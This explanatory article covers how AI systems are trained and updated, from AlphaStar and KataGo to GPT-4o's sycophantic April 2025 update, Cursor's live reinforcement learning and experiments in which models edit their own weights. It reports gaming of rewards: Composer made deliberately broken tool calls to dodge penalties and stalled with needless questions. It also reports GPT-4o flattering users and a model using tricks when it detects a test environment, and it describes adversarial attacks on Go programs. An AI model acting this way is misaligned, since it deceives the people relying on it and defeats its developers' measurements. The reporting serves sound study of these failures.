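AlphaStar is DeepMind's agent for StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build economies and armies in real time. It started by imitating human games. DeepMind then placed it in a league, regularly freezing copies of the agents and adding them as permanent opponents (DeepMind, 2019). *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, reports that the final league ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 players.

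AlphaStar's trainers weighted each opponent by (1 − *x*)^*p*, where *x* is the agent's chance of beating it, so that the agent wouldn't waste time on opponents it always beats. For example, if *p* is 2 and the agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 30% of the time, their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.49, and the agent plays about 1%, 33% and 65% of its games against them. The league also contained exploiters, agents trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. An exploiter did not have to be good at StarCraft in general. Once it had found a weakness or run out of time, a copy of it joined the league, where the main agents had to learn to beat it.

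Vinyals and colleagues tested how much the old opponents helped. In a smaller experiment, an agent trained by plain self-play had a rating of 1,519, and one trained on a mixture of self-play and past opponents had nearly the same rating, 1,540. The researchers also measured each agent's worst win rate against any of its own past versions. It was 46% on average for plain self-play and around 70% for the methods that used past opponents. The plain self-play agent was losing to strategies it used to beat, which its rating alone would not have shown.

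DeepMind froze the AlphaStar agents before they played the public. It entered three snapshots on the official European ladder: one trained only to imitate humans, one after 27 days in the league and one after 44. The last ranked above 99.8% of active human players. Blizzard Entertainment, which makes StarCraft, told players in advance in *DeepMind Research on Ladder* that AlphaStar would not learn from these games. When Blizzard changed the selection of maps shortly before the test, DeepMind limited the agents to the four maps that remained instead of retraining them.

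AlphaStar also played under anonymous accounts, so its opponents could not study it and prepare a strategy. DeepMind stopped the second round of games early because the accounts were no longer anonymous. The ranking is good evidence of the agents' strength against people who did not know what they were facing, but, as Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge, it does not measure how well the agents would have done against someone who played them repeatedly.

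### Reactive or limited memory

These histories help explain why game-playing agents appear in more than one category of Hintze's typology. *Understanding the four types of AI, from reactive robots to self-aware beings* (2016), Robohub's reprint of Hintze's essay, discusses AlphaGo and Deep Blue among the reactive machines. A guide from the online education company Coursera similarly states that machine-learning models tend to be reactive. Both descriptions fit an agent during play, when its weights are fixed and it works mainly from the position on the board.

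The business writer Bernard Marr adds that reactive machines cannot learn. This is true of Deep Blue but misleading for AlphaGo, which gained most of its skill by learning. AlphaGo counts as limited memory under Johnson's broader definition, which also covers how a system was developed, whereas Hintze was describing the agent during a match.

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar fit Hintze's own definition of limited memory even with frozen weights. Neither agent can see the whole map, so each has a network component that retains information from earlier in the game, much as Hintze's self-driving car keeps track of other vehicles. This information does not carry over to the next game. Like most chatbots, OpenAI Five chooses partly at random, so it can act differently in the same situation without having learned anything from its opponents.

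### How amateurs' tactics beat KataGo

An attacker can make as many attempts as they want against a frozen agent. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) used this to attack KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. They trained an adversary program to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The adversary could feed positions to KataGo's network and see the output, but had no access to its weights. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than copy it.

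The first adversary led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

The researchers repeated the attack on the corrected version of KataGo, and the new adversary found a different weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group and then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo searched 4,096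 positions per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than any human. Even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, it lost 36 of 50 games.

This was another non-transitive cycle, in which human amateurs can beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs. One member of the team, a strong Go player, learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. People later used the strategy against other Go programs.

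KataGo had played an enormous number of games against itself without learning to defend these rings. Self-play corrects mistakes that one side makes and the other punishes, so more of it will not correct this one if neither side ever builds and attacks such a ring. An attack that worked on the latest checkpoint also worked on a moderately older one but not on a much older one, so a security test of one checkpoint is weak evidence about another.

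In December 2022, while KataGo was still training, its developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. This helped, and by May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version that searched only 32 positions per move. But after further training against the improved versions, the adversary won 47% of games against the same version when it searched 4,096 positions per move, using a slightly different form of the ring attack. The extra training took about half as much compute as the adversary's original training. Wang and colleagues thought that much more defensive training might eventually make such attacks impractical to find.

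Tom Tseng and several of the same researchers tested that hope in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They tried three defences: training on hand-built positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with further variations on the ring. After the updates, the programs could handle particular versions of the trick but still couldn't reliably handle ring-shaped groups in general.

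### Games that learn from their players

A few commercial games have included agents that learn from the people who play them. In Black & White (2001), the player raises a giant creature and shapes its habits by stroking or slapping it. Microsoft's Forza racing series has "Drivatars", computer-controlled drivers that imitate the style of individual players. These agents are much closer to a self-updating product than AlphaGo was, because what they learn depends on the player and the studio cannot test every result before release. However, if they learn something bad, the effects are limited to the game.

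### What games make easy

A game's rules are written down, even if they change. Dota 2 changed while OpenAI Five was in training, but each change came as a new version of the software, so OpenAI could train and test on it before the next match. The users of a chatbot or a recommendation system change their habits without releasing a new version, so developers cannot train or test the system on users' future behaviour.

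Games also have a clear score, so developers can test automatically whether an update has helped. But wins and losses alone gave too little information to train OpenAI Five, so the team also rewarded it for intermediate goals such as collecting resources. This substitute score did not match winning perfectly. While looking into a failed surgery, one engineer discovered that setting 128 of the network's trained numbers to zero raised its win rate to about 55% against the unmodified version. Berner and colleagues believe training had not produced this improvement because it barely changed the substitute score. They could detect the mismatch because they could also count wins. An assistant that gives advice may have no equivalent of the final result, only substitutes such as ratings and clicks.

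A computer can replay a game any number of times. By 2019, OpenAI Five was playing an average of 250 years of Dota 2 per day, and OpenAI warned that so much experience "can be impractical outside of a game or simulated environment". In self-play, the agent always has an opponent at its own level, and failed experiments hurt nobody. By contrast, a deployed assistant gets each user's reaction once, and it may be weeks before anyone knows whether the advice was good.

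## Updates that the developer initiates

In a developer-initiated update, people decide what a system should learn from its users' reactions, and when. Companies divide the work differently, but a careful one goes through roughly these steps:

| Step | Who usually decides | Record that should remain |
|---|---|---|
| Log use | Engineers and privacy staff | Inputs, outputs and the version that produced them |
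| Choose what to learn from | Data and training staff | A dated copy of the dataset and the selection rules |
| Decide when to retrain | Product manager | The date and the reason |
| Train | Training engineers | Starting checkpoint, settings and new checkpoint |
| Compare with the old version | Evaluation staff | Both versions' results on the same cases |
| Run in shadow mode | Engineers | Both versions' outputs on live requests |
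| Release to a small share of users | Product and safety leads | Which users got which version, and when |
| Expand or roll back | A named release manager | The decision, the reasons and the old checkpoint |

Take a bank's fraud model as an example. It gives each card payment a score, and the bank blocks payments that score too high.

### From the log to a new checkpoint

With a log of payments and scores, the bank can later check the model against what happened. But if the bank blocks a payment, it may never find out whether the payment was genuine, just as a spam filter gets no feedback on the messages it blocks. The bank can fill this gap in the log by letting a small random sample of suspicious payments through, though this allows some extra fraud.

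The staff then choose which records to learn from. Customers may take weeks to dispute a payment, so the newest records don't have reliable labels yet, while very old ones reflect tricks that fraudsters no longer use. A chatbot's developer also has to decide what counts as a good answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training ChatGPT's models with a mixture of reward signals, which score whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and liked by users, among other things. People choose the signals and how much each one counts, and these choices affect how the model behaves.

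*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the decision of when to retrain as a trade-off between the cost of retraining and the cost of an older model's mistakes. A company can retrain on a schedule, when software detects drift in the data or a rise in errors, or when customers complain. Dasari's *When to Retrain* (2026) compared scheduled retraining with retraining triggered by two automatic alarms. One alarm went off when the error rate passed a threshold, and the other when it detected a statistical change in the errors. The model was frozen between retrainings, and the old version stayed in use until the new one was ready.

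Retraining on a calendar schedule worked better than retraining in response to either alarm when the data changed once, whether suddenly or gradually. On artificial data, it was 8.6 to 16 percentage points more accurate after the change. The error alarm used most of its limited retrainings on random fluctuations before the change, and the statistical alarm missed gradual change. The alarms worked better only when the data kept switching between two patterns.

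Delays also meant that, in one setting, the model got only about half of its planned updates. Retraining was due every 500 steps, but training and installing a new model took 520, so each retraining was still under way when the next one fell due. Dasari used a simple linear model and gave it the true answer right after each prediction, which a bank could not do. Under these easy conditions, a model that also learned from every example did about as well without retraining as with it.

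Engineers can train the new version from scratch or start from the current weights. Starting from the current weights is cheaper and keeps existing skills, but it can also carry over old faults. OpenAI Five, which was trained this way, ended up weaker than an agent trained from scratch. Developers of large language models often keep the result of pretraining, the long and expensive first stage on a huge body of text, and redo only the later stages. For each update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT in early 2025, OpenAI took a pretrained model and trained it to imitate good answers. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

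### From comparison to rollback

The new checkpoint must then pass a test, called a release gate, before it can replace the old one. AlphaGo Zero's 55% rule was an automatic gate. At the bank, evaluation staff run both versions on the same past payments and compare the results case by case as well as on average. Even if each version catches 900 of 1,000 known frauds, the new one may miss up to 100 that the old one caught.

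Past payments may not resemble today's, so the bank next runs the new version in shadow mode. Both versions score every live payment, but only the old version's score affects the customer. A few weeks later, when the disputes have come in, the bank can see which version was right more often.

Shadow mode is less informative for a chatbot. Users can't rate answers they never see, and their next message responds to what the old version wrote, so the new version is soon continuing a conversation that its own answers might not have led to. If the system can take actions, such as sending emails, the developer has to block them in the shadow copy, or both versions would send every email.

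To learn how people react, the developer has to let some of them use the new version. In an A/B test, a small share of users, chosen at random, get the new version while the rest keep the old one. Keeping the share small limits the harm from a bad update but also makes rare faults slow to find. If the new version makes a serious mistake in one conversation out of 100,000 and handles 1% of a million daily conversations, the mistake will occur about once every ten days.

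If the results look good, the developer expands the release in stages. If they look bad, the developer rolls back to the old checkpoint. A rollback restores the weights but does not undo what the faulty version did. The bank's customers still had their payments blocked, and notes that a chatbot wrote to its memory store remain there. The faulty version's outputs are also in the log, so they can end up in the next training set unless someone removes them.

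### What version pinning gives a customer

Many companies build products on someone else's model, which they reach through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. The customer's software must specify a model in each request. If it uses a general name, the provider can switch that name to a newer version at any time. With version pinning, the customer requests one dated version and keeps getting it until the customer changes the request or the provider withdraws the version.

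The difference can be large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through a general name of this kind. In long conversations, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test. A customer who relied on a test from the first date would have been wrong about the product two months later.

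A customer with a pinned version can test the next one on its own tasks and switch when ready. Without pinning or release notes, the customer may learn about an update only when something breaks. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed every few months in "completely undocumented and mysterious ways".

Pinning has limits. According to Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, OpenAI at that time kept its dated versions available for only a few months and required developers to switch to newer ones regularly. Pinning the weights also doesn't necessarily prevent changes to the rest of the service, such as the provider's safety filters, and a customer who stays on an old version keeps its faults.

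### What changed between two versions of GPT-4

Outsiders can also use dated versions to check what an update has changed. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same tasks. In the paper's first edition, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The share of its programs that ran as delivered and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%, and the share of sensitive questions it answered fell from 21% to 5%.

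Some readers took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Normal Tech replied that they were confusing capability (what a model can do) with behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have had a perfect score. Normal Tech tested both versions on 500 numbers that were not prime and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". Both versions usually answered without doing the divisions needed to check.

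Chen and colleagues later repeated the test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, which is about what guessing would give. Normal Tech had left out numbers divisible by a prime below 30, which are the easiest to recognise as non-primes, and this may be why the March version looked no better than the June one in its test. The June version had also mostly stopped following requests to work step by step and just answered yes or no. This change in behaviour could lower accuracy even if the model had lost no skill.

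The reply was clearly right about programming. The June version had put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. When Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code, 70% of the June programs passed the tests, compared with 52% in March. But the formatting change would still have broken a product that ran GPT-4's code directly.

An update can also improve some answers and make others worse. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Chen and colleagues found that the June version corrected some earlier errors and made new ones. Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to tell in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

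### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's tests did not prevent a worse surprise two years later. By April 2025, the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in less than a year. The next update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

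The resulting model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. It flattered people and, according to OpenAI, also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user describes a poor business idea. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal gets 70% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.68 to 0.62. If the two signals are weighted equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60, and training makes flattery more likely.

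The update went through several kinds of tests before release. Offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI had narrowed many candidates to a handful for A/B testing. Users preferred the answers of one candidate, called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

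OpenAI judges its A/B tests by users' ratings, preferences and patterns of use. These measures overlapped with the new training signal, so a model that had learned to win approval through flattery would probably do well on the test.

According to OpenAI, some expert testers who tried the model by hand found its behaviour slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a more specific concern. Employees told them that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and that it set up an internal chat channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, managers relied on the numbers and released the update.

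OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, something was clearly wrong. Late that night, the company reduced the problem without changing the weights by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults.

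OpenAI's first, short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI also cited the interaction between the changes and admitted that releasing the update had been "the wrong call". It said it would make sycophancy tests part of its release process and allow problems such as deception or a bad personality to block a release, even if A/B results were good and the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates and promised to announce even subtle changes and known limitations.

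The rollback worked technically, but it restored GG, the version from late March, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries report was also sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### A habit that spread between versions

A later case was mostly harmless but took longer to explain. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models increasingly compared things to goblins and gremlins. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI noticed that 66.7% of the mentions of goblins came from "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose, which produced only 2.5% of all responses.

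The reward for training this personality turned out to favour answers that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI applied the reward only when the model was instructed to be nerdy, but during training the mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in answers given without that instruction. Some of the models' own answers also became training examples for later models, which could reinforce the habit.

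OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. GPT-5.5 had the habit too, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress it. So even when a developer decides on every update, a fault can persist through several versions. OpenAI was at least able to trace this fault to one reward because it had stored the training outputs and scores.

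### The case against human-run pipelines

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) criticise this arrangement. They argue that developers outsource learning to human experts, and that a deployed model learns "essentially nothing". Real life always contains rare cases and keeps changing, so a larger training set cannot prepare a model for everything it will meet. When conditions change too much, people have to collect new data and build a new model. A child, by contrast, learns from whatever happens and chooses what to pay attention to.

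They propose a system that would run the cycle itself. One part would learn by observing and another by acting. A third, which they call System M, would select the data, adjust the rewards and decide when to learn and when to act. They write that researchers, engineers and students currently do this work.

This is a fair description of who does what in the retraining cycle, and the delays that Dupoux and colleagues object to are real. Their phrase "essentially nothing" is accurate for the weights of deployed products but leaves out memory stores. They know of methods that adapt a model during use, but consider them minor variations on a rigid system. Their alternative is a proposal without experiments to support it, and they think fully autonomous learning of broad scope is probably decades away.

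They also accept that a system with more freedom to explore is harder to keep to its intended goals, and that people may need to audit System M and be able to intervene in it. Human-run updating makes auditing and intervention easier because each round produces a dated checkpoint with fixed weights. Testers can examine the same model that users will get, and the developer can restore it if its successor is worse. OpenAI's testers overlooked or underrated a serious fault in April 2025, but the company had kept the previous version and could restore it within about a day.

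## Systems that update automatically from use

When a bank retrains its fraud model by hand, someone has to choose the records, start the training and approve the release. Software can do any of these jobs by following a rule that engineers wrote beforehand. For example, software might retrain the model every Sunday night, and a manager might still approve the result on Monday. How automatic a system is therefore depends on whether people or software decide which data to use, when to train, what to change, whether the result passes, and when it goes live.

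Deciding which data count includes deciding how to score them, for example whether a click counts as a success. People usually choose the loss, the step size and which weights can change, and gradient descent calculates the change to each weight. The release gate determines whether the result passes, and it can be automatic, as AlphaGo Zero's was.

### Recommendation and advertising

Recommendation and advertising systems are the classic case for automating nearly all of the update process. A new video has no viewing history, and interest in it may be gone by the next day, so weekly retraining would be too slow. Feedback is also fast, because a user watches or skips within seconds, and one bad recommendation does little harm.

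In *Monolith* (2022), Liu, Zou and colleagues at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, described a recommendation system built to update automatically from use. Its model kept a separate row of weights for each user and each item. The software matched every user action with the information the model had when it made the recommendation, and trained the model on the pair. About once a minute, it copied the changed rows to the machines that served users. The rest of the network changed more slowly, so ByteDance copied it less often. To keep the system fast, ByteDance also made full backups infrequently and accepted that a machine failure could wipe out recent learning. The company may well have changed the design since then.

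### Cursor Tab and the 25% threshold

Developers began updating language models this way later. Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI, and its Tab feature predicts what a programmer will do next. If the model is confident enough, the editor suggests the predicted action, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025) reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handled over 400 million requests a day. Cursor released new versions to users several times a day and trained on their reactions, while most other providers released a new model every few months.

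Cursor wanted to stop distracting people with unwanted suggestions. One way to do this is to put a filter in front of the model. In 2022 the programmer Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, a rival product, calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself not to make suggestions that users were unlikely to want.

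Jain explains the method with a simplified reward. The model gets 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only if *p* is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, which is better than making no suggestion, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. A model that maximises its reward therefore makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. This threshold follows from the rewards, so nobody has to program it into the model. To get a threshold of 40%, Cursor would only need to change the rewards to 0.6 and −0.4. The reward Cursor actually used was more complicated and took into account the size of the suggestion and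 the possibility of jumping to another place in the code.

### The policy gradient

The reward depends on what the user does, so Cursor cannot calculate its gradient directly. The policy gradient gets around this. A policy, here the Tab model, gives each possible action *a* a probability *π*(*a*|*s*, *θ*), where *s* is the state of the user's code and *θ* is the weights. If *J*(*θ*) is the average reward *R*, then

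∇*J*(*θ*) = E[∇log *π*(*a*|*s*, *θ*) · *R*(*s*, *a*)]

where E stands for the average over the situations that come up and the actions that the model takes in them.

The formula follows in two steps. In any situation, the average reward is the sum of each action's probability times its reward. Changing the weights changes the probabilities but not the rewards, so the gradient is the sum of ∇*π* · *R*. Since ∇*π* equals *π* · ∇log *π*, this sum is the average of ∇log *π* · *R* over the model's actions. Cursor can estimate that average from its logs, without knowing how users would have reacted to suggestions they never saw.

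Suppose a single weight *w* controls how often the model makes a certain kind of suggestion, with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*w*)). At *w* = 0, the model makes the suggestion half the time, and the gradient of the log-probability of making it is 0.5. An acceptance then contributes 0.5 × 0.75 = +0.375 to the gradient estimate, a rejection contributes 0.5 × −0.25 = −0.125, and making no suggestion contributes nothing. If users accept 40% of these suggestions, 20% of requests end in an acceptance and 30% in a rejection, so the average per request is 0.2 × 0.375 − 0.3 × 0.125 = +0.0375. The weight goes up, and the model makes the suggestion more often. If users accept only 20%, the average is −0.0125, and the model makes the suggestion less often.

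In the first case, users reject 60% of the suggestions they see, so most of the feedback pushes the weight in the wrong direction. The model still learns the right thing because each acceptance counts three times as much as a rejection. This effect only shows reliably with a lot of data, so the method suits a product with hundreds of millions of requests a day.

The formula only works with on-policy data, because it averages over the current model's actions. If an update leads the model to replace one kind of suggestion with another, logs from before the update contain almost no reactions to the new kind. Cursor therefore has to release each new checkpoint to users before it can calculate the next step. In September 2025, releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours. If requests arrived at an even rate, Cursor would receive about 25 to 33 million in that time.

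According to Jain, the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate. If the second figure is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but rejected fewer. At a hypothetical starting rate of 30%, users would have accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model and rejected 70. The new model would have made 79 suggestions, of which users would have accepted about 30 and rejected 49. Having fewer unwanted suggestions is a real improvement for someone trying to concentrate. But the comparison is between two models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the live training, and an accepted suggestion may still contain a bug.

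### A new Composer every five hours

In March 2026 Cursor applied the same idea to Composer, a much larger model that works as an agent, reading files, running commands and editing code over many steps. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments. A simulated computer can be very close to a real one, but the person who gives the instructions and judges the result is much harder to simulate. Training on live use avoids having to simulate that person.

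Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint. Software turns the users' reactions into rewards, and training then adjusts all the model's weights. Because the new version of Composer may be worse in unexpected ways, Cursor runs it through test suites, including its own CursorBench, and deploys it if there is no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours. Jain does not mention such a check before release for Tab. Jackson and colleagues do not say whether a person also approves each release of Composer.

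Cursor reports an A/B test with Composer 1.5. Its edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before answers fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to know how much the two smaller changes mean. It is also unclear how independent the test was of the training, because Cursor has not published the full reward. If the reward already counted edits that remain in the code, the model improved on something it was trained to do.

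Live training cannot produce such a model from scratch, because nobody would use a bad model and so it would get no feedback. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, made this point in Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, recorded shortly after the model's launch. Cursor trains the model in simulation to reason and use its tools before putting it in front of users.

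Simulation also gives clearer feedback, because developers can have the model attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts. In live use, the model gets one attempt, and if it fails, the task may simply have been hard. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provided much of the computing infrastructure, called the live stage the "cherry on top". He said a failed attempt in simulation wastes only some computing time, whereas one in live use gives a customer a bad experience.

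The length of the cycle depends on the users as well as the engineers. In March 2026 most of Composer's interactions were short, and feedback came within an hour. If an agent works alone for half a day, its user can judge the finished job. That judgement is more informative than a reaction to one edit, but it comes later and less often. Cassano expected Cursor would eventually have to lengthen the cycle for this reason. Jackson and colleagues were exploring versions of Composer adapted to particular organisations. Each would be a different model with its own updates to test.

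### Two ways around the reward

Composer twice found ways to avoid a bad score without doing better work, a problem that researchers call reward hacking.

The first involved tool calls, the fixed-format requests Composer writes to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Because those examples were then discarded, it received no negative reward for them.

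In a hypothetical case where success earns 1, failure earns −1 and the chance of success is 20%, a genuine attempt earns −0.6 on average, while a broken request, which is discarded, earns nothing. Policy-gradient training then makes genuine attempts at such tasks less likely. Since the probabilities of all actions add up to one, broken requests become more likely even though nothing rewards them. Tab's zero reward for making no suggestion works the same way, but there Cursor wanted the model to hold back. Cursor fixed the problem with broken requests by keeping them in the data and counting them as failures.

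The second evasion was harder to define as a fault. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it incurred no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. A good assistant should sometimes do this, so Cursor could not simply penalise questions. But nothing in the reward made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing, and without a change the share of responses with edits would have kept dropping steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

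Jackson and colleagues accept that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk, because the model can exploit every step between the user's reaction and the final score, but they argue that reward hacking is also harder to get away with. In simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the simulation contradicts it. Real users want their work done and will complain when the model cheats, so each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

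That last claim is true, but it assumes the problem is already solved. In both of Cursor's examples, the reward did not capture what users wanted, and the model raised its score by cheating. Jackson and colleagues credit monitoring, not complaints, with revealing the needless questions, and they do not explain how they found the broken tool calls. In both cases, the loop did not correct itself, because Cursor's staff had to recognise the fault and rewrite the rule.

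Monitoring can also catch cheating in simulation. Cursor found reward hacking while training Composer 2.5 on artificial tasks and diagnosed it with monitoring tools, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Live and simulated training therefore differ less than the argument suggests.

Users can also object only to what they notice, so a change with a hidden security flaw may stay in the code for months and count as a success throughout. With GPT-4o, users' approval was part of the problem.

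The argument is still partly right. Whether an edit survives in a real project is better evidence than a score in an artificial one, and a user's complaint gives information that no simulator can. Live training also removes one kind of cheating. Cassano said in the podcast that a model can sometimes tell it is in a fake environment and then uses tricks it wouldn't use in production.

All the figures for Tab and Composer come from Cursor, which sells both, and no outside group has published a check of them.

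### Whether Cursor still does this

Cassano confirmed in the podcast in the spring of 2026 that Cursor was shipping a new version every few hours, but what has happened since is less clear. Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May and attributed its improvements to larger-scale training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by July Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI had acquired Cursor and was launching a new model, Grok 4.5.

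Cursor describes Grok 4.5 as a joint product, trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data that include users' interactions with code and tools. According to Cursor, its successor, Grok 4.7, has a larger base model and a longer training run. In early November, Grok 4.7 was the model featured on Cursor's front page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*. Users' activity in Cursor therefore still shapes its models, but at least some of it now does so through large, named releases of the traditional kind. Tab and Composer may still update every few hours, but Cursor's announcements of the new models are no evidence either way.

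### Models that write their own updates

In all these products, gradient descent determines what changes in the model. In one line of research, the model itself determines part of this. The models described below are experimental, and none is a deployed product that updates itself during use.

SEAL (Zweiger, Pari et al., *Self-Adapting Language Models*, 2025) lets a model control part of its own training. The model writes the training examples and picks some of the training settings, and a fixed fine-tuning procedure uses these to produce a low-rank adapter. *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes the model as choosing what to train on, while gradient descent determines how every weight changes. SEAL discards the adapted weights after each episode, so the changes do not build up.

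In November 2026 several groups dropped gradient descent as well. The work began with a blog post by Rikiya Takehi and colleagues, who had asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to improve a small open model by editing its weights like code. Astra traced the small model's failures to one direction in its internal representation and removed that direction in two layers. This changed 0.016% of the weights and raised the small model's score on 500 mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. Others then asked whether a model could do the same to itself.

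*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* describes how the 27-billion-weight model changed its own weights. In each session, the model gets its graded answers to practice problems and can write programs that read and change its weights. It can run itself up to 20 times to compare its answers with and without an edit or to inspect its internal states. The software blocks all gradient calculations. In the better version of the experiment, a fixed program then tests the edit on practice problems that the model could not use, and the model decides whether to submit the edit.

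The model submitted an edit in three of the first eight such sessions and withdrew in the other five. Two of the three edits produced statistically significant gains on new problems, of 4.0 and 6.6 percentage points. The larger gain came from raising one kind of setting by 0.5 in every layer that has it. The base model often had the right result but repeated itself until it hit the length limit. After the edit, fewer answers reached that limit, so the edit seems mainly to have helped the model finish.

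In a second experiment, Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix in a copy of the model with strong noise, which reduced the copy's accuracy from 58.5% to zero. They told the model only that some values were corrupted. It located the damaged matrix and capped the extreme values there, but it also capped values in 19 healthy matrices. The copy's accuracy recovered to 33.0%. Changing only the damaged matrix would have raised it to 55.0%, so the unnecessary changes lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points, or 40% of the possible recovery.

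The smaller models of the same family failed at both tasks. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit. The 4-billion model added random noise to its weights. The edited versions solved none of its test problems, but it kept adding edits and withdrew them only at the end. The 9-billion model tested its edit only on problems it already got wrong, so the test could not reveal a loss of accuracy. It submitted the edit, and its accuracy on new problems fell from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, though each of the smaller models had only one session per task.

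An even smaller model did improve itself when a fixed program decided which edits to keep. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-WSP*, had a model with 0.8 billion weights choose parts of itself to change, and tested every valid edit on practice questions. One successful edit changed only 16 numbers. In the best results, the model's score rose from 11.8% to 62.2% on school mathematics problems and from 7.0% to 32.2% on harder ones.

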